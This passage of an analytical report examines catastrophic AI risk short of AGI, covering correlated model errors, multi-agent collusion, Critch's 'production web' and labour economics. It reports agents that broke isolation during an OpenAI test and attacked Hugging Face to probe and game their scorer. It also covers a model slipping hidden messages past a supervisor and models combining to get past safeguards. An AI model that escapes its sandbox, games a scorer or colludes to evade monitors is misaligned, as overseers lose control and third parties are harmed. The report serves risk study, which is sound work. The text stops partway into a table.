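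Pooling the abilities of several models is hard. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models the same mixed set of questions. The best model answered 92.3% correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so a coordinator that always picked the right model would have gained 4.4 percentage points. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing. The best achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which may have been luck. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a wider gap on legal questions. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote only 84.3%.

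Both tests concern choosing one answer from several. The agents in the financial report instead divide a job into parts, which a group might do well even if it is poor at choosing between answers.

### Whether a capable group counts as AGI

If AGI has to be a single system, a patchwork of agents isn't AGI, however much it can do. Tomašev and colleagues would count it as AGI, because they treat the whole network as the system and describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs". Companies raise a similar puzzle, since few people would deny that an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner even though none of its employees could build one alone.

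Whether a catastrophe caused by a patchwork of AI systems counts as one without AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition includes the patchwork as a whole, the catastrophe can't be an example of one that happens before AGI or in a world where AGI is never built. Otherwise, it could be an example of either.

A patchwork of AI systems would differ from a single AGI in how people could test, detect and stop it. A laboratory can test one model before releasing it, but no laboratory has the whole patchwork, and it may have no clear arrival date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. If somebody switched off one agent, others could take over its work, but the group depends on links between its members, which people can cut.

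The group may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the idea of a patchwork AGI becomes trivial if human members can supply any missing skill, because a company whose staff use chatbots can already do most things. They look at who sets the objectives. If the agents chose the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as moving a parcel, the group would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

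A group of AI systems that together could do everything people do would be about as hard to stop as a single AGI, because it too could respond to defenders in any field. Calling the result a catastrophe without AGI would be largely a matter of terminology. The better case for risk without AGI involves groups that fall well short of full generality. One agent might be good at breaking into networks, a second at persuasion and a third at moving money. Together they could be dangerous even if they were all very bad at chemistry, and a regulator who examined one model at a time could approve all three. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues of how individually safe models can get past safeguards in combination.

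### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents acted together without being asked to. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the investigation, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices along with a researcher from Redwood Research.

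Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents assigned work to one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to produce information for the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone.

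This is strong evidence that joint capability can arise without anyone planning it. It also fits Tomašev and colleagues' prediction that AI agents will coordinate easily, partly because many are copies of one model.

The incident in OpenAI's test is much weaker evidence about less capable systems. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. To organise themselves, they had to read, plan, delegate and explain. These are broad skills, and a narrower system such as a pricing program can't ask another program for help. METR had no comparison group of weaker agents, so the incident doesn't show how much skill each member needs before a group becomes more capable than its parts. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined in.

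GPT-5.6 Sol was not superhuman at everything. It had failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, and the incident came two months before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September. If AGI dates from that September, the incident was a case of dangerous joint action before AGI, though the harm was far from catastrophic. The counts are approximate because the investigators had six days on site, lacked data on a small part of the activity, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

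The group also shared a mistake. Its members assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents may have reasoned alike, or one may have passed the error to the rest, but in either case hundreds of additional agents did not correct it.

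### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that ten systems guard against the same danger, that each fails 1% of the time, and that disaster follows only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If the danger arose once a day, all ten would fail together about once in 270 million billion years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a component that all ten share, such as the same language model. The component fails 0.1% of the time, and when it does, all ten systems fail. They can still fail separately, but the chance of ten separate failures at once is negligible. The joint probability is therefore about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times as high as before, even though nine-tenths of each system's failures are still independent. At that rate, the disaster would happen about once every three years.

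Adding more systems hardly helps. Two systems with the shared component would fail together about 0.108% of the time, and ten or a thousand would fail together about 0.1% of the time. Perfecting the parts they don't share would make almost no difference either. The owner has to make the shared component more reliable or add a safeguard that doesn't use it.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

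Using models from different companies may not prevent shared faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random guessing would have produced agreement of 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

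Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, whereas only about 0.3% would have received none if the rankings had been independent.

More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They converted the correlation between the models' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

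equivalent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, the formula gives no more than 1.8 independent judges, no matter how many judges are added.

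Shared errors make one model a much less reliable check on another. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two models that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 5%, compared with about 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore miss roughly six in ten of the first model's errors.

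Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The overlap varies greatly with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors correlated at 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different set of tasks, where eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Smaller models also share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026),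 30 of them making rough numerical estimates were worth about 1.65 independent models.

Hard questions or errors in the answer key may explain some of this overlap, but difficulty doesn't explain all of it. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often the open-weight judges failed on each question, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. Difficulty also wouldn't explain why failing models choose the same wrong answer, which they did 87% of the time in the test on Colombian law.

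These experiments measure mistakes on test questions, so they can't establish the one-tenth used in the arithmetic above, which is the share of failures in a power station or a bank that have a common cause. But they do make it unwise to assume that the share is close to zero.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the case where similar agents fail together. An operator may not notice the failure, because ten agents with the same blind spot will agree with one another, which looks like confirmation. The institute recommends treating unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or new situation as a possible warning sign.

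### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also cause harm together when none of them is faulty. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works well if everybody follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

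In a conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that is worse for all of them than some available alternative. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. One agent's overfishing often led the others to take more too.

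Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually at somebody else's expense. In a 2020 experiment, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. They tried different prices and repeated what had been profitable. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others made undercutting unprofitable by cutting theirs for a while before gradually returning to the high price.

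Pricing algorithms may also have colluded in real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt them widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% where two competing stations had both adopted them. That rise would be expected from collusion, but the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide because the stations chose whether to use the software.

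Collusion between AI systems matters for catastrophic risk because many plans for controlling powerful AI use one system to supervise another. If the two learned to collude, the supervisor would be useless. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable supervisor 26% of the time, more often than weaker models did.

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, so it is mostly a danger with limited systems. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents improve. But the pricing programs colluded without much ability, so collusion is a risk even without AGI.

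### From a shared fault to a catastrophe

The largest recent failure with a common cause happened on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It didn't involve advanced AI. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most of the machines were working again within about a week. The fault affected computers worldwide almost at once, but it was far from a global catastrophe because engineers still had other computers, telephones and electricity to repair the damage.

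A shared fault would be much more dangerous if it also disabled the means of recovery. If the same model ran power grids, scheduled repair crews and routed emergency calls, a single error could cause a blackout and prevent people from ending it. The arithmetic treats failures as random, but an attacker could make such a failure more likely by finding an input that misleads the model and using it everywhere on the same day. These dangers don't depend on whether the model is AGI, so shared faults support all three claims (never-AGI, before-AGI and bystander-AGI). No one has shown that infrastructure is this dependent on one model today.

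Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for networks of agents: the design of the market where agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They acknowledge that the layers are robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If the monitoring software runs on the same model as the agents, for example, it could have the same blind spots.

Mixing different kinds of models can make shared errors less likely, but it can also lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies alone. A bank or a power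 company would notice the lower accuracy every day but would benefit from the extra independence only in a rare joint failure, and most of that benefit would go to other people. Many companies would therefore probably buy the same few models if left to choose for themselves.

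## Economic competition that removes people from production

Competition can lead a power company to buy the most accurate model on the market, even though its rivals run the same one. The same pressure could lead companies to replace their managers, engineers and eventually almost all their employees with AI. In Andrew Critch's 2021 story, the "production web", this pressure leads to human extinction without a war, a malicious person or a single dominant AI system.

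### The production web

Critch tells the story in several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Version 1a begins with managers.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions.
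2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts. Companies in nearly every industry automate layers of management, sometimes including the chief executive. Those that hold back fall behind.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Together they form a web that needs nothing from outside companies.
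4. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.
5. The web sells people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Its companies make deals too quickly for human-run banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the trade.
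6. Company boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can win a case against the companies either, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well.
7. People finally agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the companies defend their facilities well and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
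8. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

By the seventh step, the web is prepotent AI in Critch and Krueger's sense, although no company set out to build it. Most people's lives improve until then, so they have little reason to object. The last step, like the human fragility argument, relies on people and machines having different needs.

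### Who automates first

In version 1b, the first products write software from plain-language instructions, and companies use them to automate engineering jobs, sometimes up to the chief technology officer. One company later develops software that makes management decisions.

Version 1c again starts with the automation of managers, but some banks also automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. When alarmed citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, and people die out in this version too.

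Critch uses the three versions to explain a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because people can swap places between the front and the back without changing where the group ends up. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

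In the production web, competition keeps production moving toward automation. Critch describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations. A company that keeps its human managers closes deals more slowly and has higher costs, so it loses business to more automated companies and then either automates or shrinks. Both responses increase the automated share of production, whether managers, engineers or bankers lose their jobs first.

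The strength of the loop depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose highly automated companies produce 1% of an industry's output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's grows by 5% a year. They would take about 94 years to produce half the industry's output. At 20% a year they would take about 25 years, and at 50% about 11. If human supervision made companies more reliable and therefore more profitable, the ratio would shrink and competition would favour companies that kept their staff.

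If Critch is right about the loop, fixing or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place. He recommends making individual systems strongly averse to pushing people out and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what that level is. He doesn't think every such process is harmful, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition between ways of regulating AI.

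The three versions illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it, because Critch decided how each would end. One reviewer of Critch's post doubted the assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may reject an automated service.

A fourth version, 1d, takes roughly two years. Automated organisations that trade in a digital currency learn to uncover companies' secrets, run news sites that make the organisations popular, and give people free houses. They then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Software that could do all this would be hard to describe as less than AGI, so version 1d is little help in understanding the risk without AGI.

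### Trade leverage

People have trade leverage when others need their work, purchases or permission. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and a government can refuse a permit. In version 1a, the companies stop needing human workers, then come to sell mostly to one another, and finally become able to operate without anyone's permission.

In 2016 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a similar economy, which he called an "ascended economy". He began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. He then replaced the workers and the chief executive with machines, the shareholders with banks that lend only to increase their own value, and the customers with lorries that carry raw materials. The company still makes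 batteries, but it no longer serves any human purpose. Critch cites this as a forerunner of the production web, along with ARCHES, his earlier report with Krueger. ARCHES listed the economic displacement of people among its risks, and Critch describes that part as treating unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction.

Horses are the usual precedent for people being displaced from production. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Nobody set out to reduce their numbers, but once tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply, most horses were no longer worth the cost of feeding. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them.

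### Labour's share of output

Economists have a standard way to describe how easily machines can replace workers. If K is the quantity of machines, including AI, and L is the quantity of human labour, a simple version with equal weights is

output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r)

If employers pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, the share of output that goes to labour is

labour's share = 1 ÷ (1 + (K/L)^r)

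The number r measures how easily machines can replace workers. Its maximum is 1, which means a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, as a self-service till nearly is for a cashier. When r is below zero, machines and workers can't produce anything without each other, just as lorries deliver nothing without drivers. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, companies use about 2% more machines per worker.

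With one machine per worker, labour's share is 50% for any value of r. The table shows labour's share as the number of machines per worker rises, and the output that would be lost if everybody stopped working when there were 100 machines per worker.

| r | Elasticity | Labour's share, K/L = 100 | Labour's share, K/L = 10,000 | Output lost in a total strike, K/L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
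| 0.5 | 2 | 9% | 1% | 17% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 91% | 99% | 100% |

The last column roughly measures how much bargaining power people get from their work. If every worker on Earth went on strike, the machines' owners would lose 17% of output when r is 0.5, which they might accept. When r is −0.5, they would lose all of it, so workers would be in an excellent position to bargain.

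Pay can rise even as labour's share of output falls. With r at 0.5, going from one machine per worker to 100 raises output about thirtyfold, so total pay rises to 5.5 times its original level while labour's share drops from 50% to 9%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same pattern in a fuller model, which treats ordinary physical capital separately from AI. In that model, more AI reduces labour's share when the elasticity is above 1, but reduces wages only when it is above about 3. Between those values, people become richer and less necessary at the same time, as they do for most of Critch's story.

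Labour's share may also recover if automation creates new kinds of human work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share falls while companies adopt AI, then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. The model's values are illustrative, but even the lower share leaves workers with a great deal of bargaining power.

Nobody knows the right value of r for AI. Estimates of the elasticity for ordinary capital fall on both sides of 1. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such economy-wide figures are a poor guide to AI's effects in a particular company or industry, because "capital" combines too many different things. The review also objects to treating substitution as a fixed property of a technology. The same software can replace workers in one company and help them in another,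 depending on how managers divide the tasks.

### Whether one remaining human task is enough

If production still requires some human task, the displacement of workers stalls. With r at −0.5 and a fixed number of workers, unlimited machines would raise output to only four times its starting level. If the production web automated its mines, factories and offices but still needed people to repair its power stations, repair crews would become the bottleneck as the factories multiplied. Their pay would rise sharply, and they could stop the whole web by striking.

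Critch's ending therefore requires AI to do everything the web depends on. This is a demanding condition, but in principle it requires less than AGI, because the web doesn't depend on raising children, writing novels or looking after the sick. Thousands of specialised machines could also divide the work, each able to do only a small part of it.

Some of the work, however, is open-ended. Somebody has to repair a machine that fails in a new way, negotiate with a supplier who has changed the terms, and redesign a factory when a mineral runs out. Critch gives these tasks to software that resolves staff conflicts, negotiates creatively and improves its own programs. Such software is close to AGI, or at least to the patchwork of agents that Tomašev and colleagues would call AGI. The complete production web probably needs AGI-like breadth across the economy, even if no single system has it.

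A partial loss of trade leverage requires much less automation than a total loss. Suppose that repairing the world's power stations took only 5,000 specialists. They could demand almost anything, but the other eight billion people would have no more leverage from their work than if the stations repaired themselves. An essential human task protects people in general only if many of them can do it, or if the few who can do it bargain on behalf of the rest.

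Critch now places the process after AGI. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* (2024), he estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance to "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually hand the Earth over to AGI after it is developed and die from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or a combination of them. In 2021 he had put the probability of extinction through a gradual race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, and the probability of a takeover by a single system at about 3%.

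In his newer account, AGI comes first and displaces people, so the account is poor evidence for never-AGI or before-AGI and a poor example of bystander-AGI. The 2021 story fits before-AGI better, but only if software that falls short of AGI can run an economy without people.

### Christiano's objection

In the comments under the 2021 story, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected that it rests on an unstated assumption that the AI is misaligned. An AI system is aligned with its owner if it tries to do what the owner wants. Christiano accepted that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible. But he argued that it would still give its shareholders the proceeds, and that if food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. He asked Critch to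 describe the specific decisions by which an aligned chief executive would stop benefiting people.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the automated chief executive at first checks regularly with its board, but this slows the company down, so the board tells it to check less often. The automated executive warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never agree on how. Critch blames the boards' failure to bargain as much as the software.

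Christiano considered this a clear case of misalignment. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent systems that keep their owner happy from day to day while gradually leading to the owner's death. An owner shouldn't have to check every day that an assistant isn't taking their property.

They also disagreed about the cost of looking after people. Christiano argued that companies which only accumulate would overtake others very slowly. He estimated that if one group saves 95% of its income and everybody else saves 99%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction saved, the loss is only about a third. A group that saved only 50% would keep about 1% of its original share but would still be about 100 times richer than before, which is plenty for food and air if somebody enforces its property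 rights.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a subculture that valued only efficiency might make its country more productive and push rival countries to copy it. Christiano asked why that subculture would win. He argued that people who care about human welfare can also invest, and that American manufacturers have no reason to share their best methods with Chinese ones just because both want to produce more. Critch answered that the parts of each organisation that bargain best with outsiders could grow to dominate it, with every step looking sensible to the organisation. He did not offer the kind of concrete example Christiano wanted.

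Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that a few governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown and are willing to regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. He argued that an honest AI adviser would tell their leaders that they too were about to die. Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment would eliminate most of the risk. Critch still thought there was at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would keep giving up control until everyone was dead.

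Rohin Shah suggested that the story needs both misaligned AI and a failure to cooperate, and would be implausible if either were missing. Critch agreed. By the end, he and Christiano still disagreed about which problem an additional researcher should work on, and about how reliable AI has to be before companies deploy it. Critch expected companies to settle for software reliable enough to give each of them an advantage, which might not be reliable enough to keep humanity safe. They left the question of reliability open, partly because confidentiality agreements covered much of the information about company policies.

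Christiano's objection is a strong argument against extinction by accident, because the web could destroy the air only if every owner's software ignored an interest that every owner obviously has. But the objection applies only to people who own shares, and many don't. A company perfectly aligned with its owners could make them immensely rich and owe nothing to the workers it replaced, who would then depend on tax-funded support or charity.

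By 2024 Critch had given a different reason why owners might let people die out. *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* predicts that an increasingly powerful minority of people will be content for machines to replace humanity. This avoids Christiano's objection, since the machines could be perfectly aligned with those people. It also means that extinction would result from a faction's deliberate choice rather than a failure to coordinate. One commenter replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the main difficulty would be getting them to recognise the danger in time.

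### Adoption and employment in 2026

If companies that automate slowly were already losing out to competitors, AI use should be spreading quickly and workers should be losing their jobs. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms said they used AI, rising to 22% eight months later, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is fast for a business technology, but at the same pace it would take about another 13 years for every firm to use AI. The survey also counts firms that use AI only in minor ways, such as a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot but still needs bakers.

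The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. One explanation is that AI does the routine tasks companies used to give beginners, while experienced workers have practical knowledge that AI lacks.

The gap has other possible explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax rules made software development more expensive. All three affected programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, and some of the decline in hiring began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the first version of the study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies. This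 method removes the effect of shocks to a company's whole staff, but not of shocks that mainly affect beginners, such as a decision to stop training graduates until interest rates fall. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data are not sufficient to determine how much.

The gap would fall far short of the production web even if AI explained all of it. It concerns one age group in certain jobs, and the new paper's title reports that displacement isn't widespread. The gap could still be an early stage of the process, because a company that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff and have another reason to automate.

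According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. We would expect this pattern if people remain the bottleneck. For example, if writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56%.

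The result suggests that coding software and human judgement currently need each other, as machines and workers do when r is negative. But releases could catch up quickly if AI became good at testing and reviewing, or if companies reorganised so that fewer people had to approve each change.

### The case that diffusion is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect such bottlenecks to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They treat inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not change the economy suddenly.

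Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around many small motors, which took around forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because companies have to prove that a system is reliable and regulators have to approve it. They also expect many people to move into jobs instructing and supervising AI.

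This challenges the control loop more directly than Christiano's objection does. Critch assumes that companies gain by removing human checks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly supervised AI will often be bad for business, so competition would favour companies that kept people in charge. Self-driving cars fit their argument. Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and Cruise's owner later abandoned the business. Its more cautious rival Waymo kept expanding.

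The argument works best where failures are quick and visible. A crash is reported the same day, but the harm in the production web builds up over years while customers enjoy low prices. New companies could also spread automation faster than old ones can reorganise, since a firm that starts with AI managers has no departments to redesign. If each step still gives companies an advantage, slow adoption would only delay the outcome Critch describes. Forty years of adoption would push it past 2050, the date by which he fears humanity could be extinct.

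A delay would still matter a great deal, because Version 1a depends on companies moving faster than the banks and regulators that might have stopped them, and governments can pass many laws in forty years. The figures on firms and on software releases favour Narayanan and Kapoor so far. But both sets of figures cover a period when human work was still essential in most companies, so they don't show how companies would compete if it stopped being essential.

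### Keeping people economically necessary

Critch responded by starting to work on AI for health care. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, he writes that he wants humanity to achieve "regulatory capture" relative to machines. The term usually describes an industry gaining control over its regulators. Critch hopes that industries that care for people will grow rich enough from AI to defend policies that keep people alive, since they would go out of business without human customers.

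Several readers doubted that this could last. One asked how people would keep control of regulation once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Another predicted that machines would expand so much faster that any industry specific to humans would become a tiny part of the economy. In his replies, Critch agreed that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. He put humanity's chance of succeeding at around 15%.

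The plan also requires patients who can pay. A hospital company has a commercial reason to keep people alive only while they or their government can pay for care. If wages dwindled, that money would have to come from shares, pensions or taxes. Courts and parliaments would then have to keep protecting those payments for people who could no longer threaten to strike.

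## Small harms that accumulate and human influence that wears away

The courts and parliaments that would have to protect people without bargaining power could change as AI spreads. Researchers have described two ways this could slowly go wrong. In the first, many modest harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In the second, people lose their influence over institutions that otherwise keep working, possibly without any shock.

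### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

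An accumulative catastrophe could end as suddenly as a decisive one, just as a rusted bridge can fall in seconds when a heavy lorry crosses it. Keeping that lorry off the bridge would not remove the rust, and another lorry would come later. Similarly, preventing one triggering event would only postpone an accumulative catastrophe, whereas preventing the superintelligence would be enough to avert a decisive one.

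People who worry about extinction usually treat the smaller disruptions, such as deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, as a separate and less serious subject. Kasirzadeh thinks the separation is a mistake, because these familiar harms could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter uses the same division, and its accumulative risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, mass unemployment, and enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

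### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters in MISTER stand for five groups of harms.

- Manipulation: AI assistants send people propaganda tailored to their beliefs and adjust it as they respond. Each success makes the next attempt easier, and rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
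- Insecurity: criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities. They later combine the devices into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and fake messages imitate people's friends so well that private communication becomes unreliable.
- Surveillance and erosion of Trust: democracies adopt the monitoring once typical of dictatorships. People censor themselves because somebody might be watching.
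- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and automated trading makes markets unstable.
- Rights infringement: governments and companies use the data they collect to profile people unfairly, and fear of this further discourages dissent.

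The insecurity leads to the trigger, an AI-driven attack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. After years of manipulation, people no longer believe officials, which makes the riots harder to calm. Small errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become large under conditions the systems weren't designed for. Governments preoccupied with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

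Recovery is meant to become impossible at this last stage. A country can normally repair a damaged grid with parts and engineers from abroad, but in 2040 every country needs them at once, few trust one another, and some are at war. Several earlier steps are plausible too. For example, engineers can restore power faster if residents follow instructions, so distrust could well prolong a blackout. The engineered pathogens are probably the most lethal item on the list, but they play no part in the final collapse.

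The argument is weakest in moving from a terrible collapse to a permanent one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and was above its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021. Kasirzadeh's scenario better supports a weaker version of her hypothesis, which she also mentions, in which accumulated harms lead to a global catastrophe.

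Most of MISTER requires no AGI. The hijacked devices, fake messages and monitoring all extend existing technology, so this part supports all three claims about risk without AGI. The economic part requires more capable AI. In the 2040 it describes, AI maintains and improves itself and does creative work, so few new jobs have replaced the old ones.

### How existing AI could raise other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat existing AI as a risk factor and diagram how it could lead to catastrophe, with today's AI on one side and the sources of existential risk on the other.

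| Source of risk | How existing AI could raise it |
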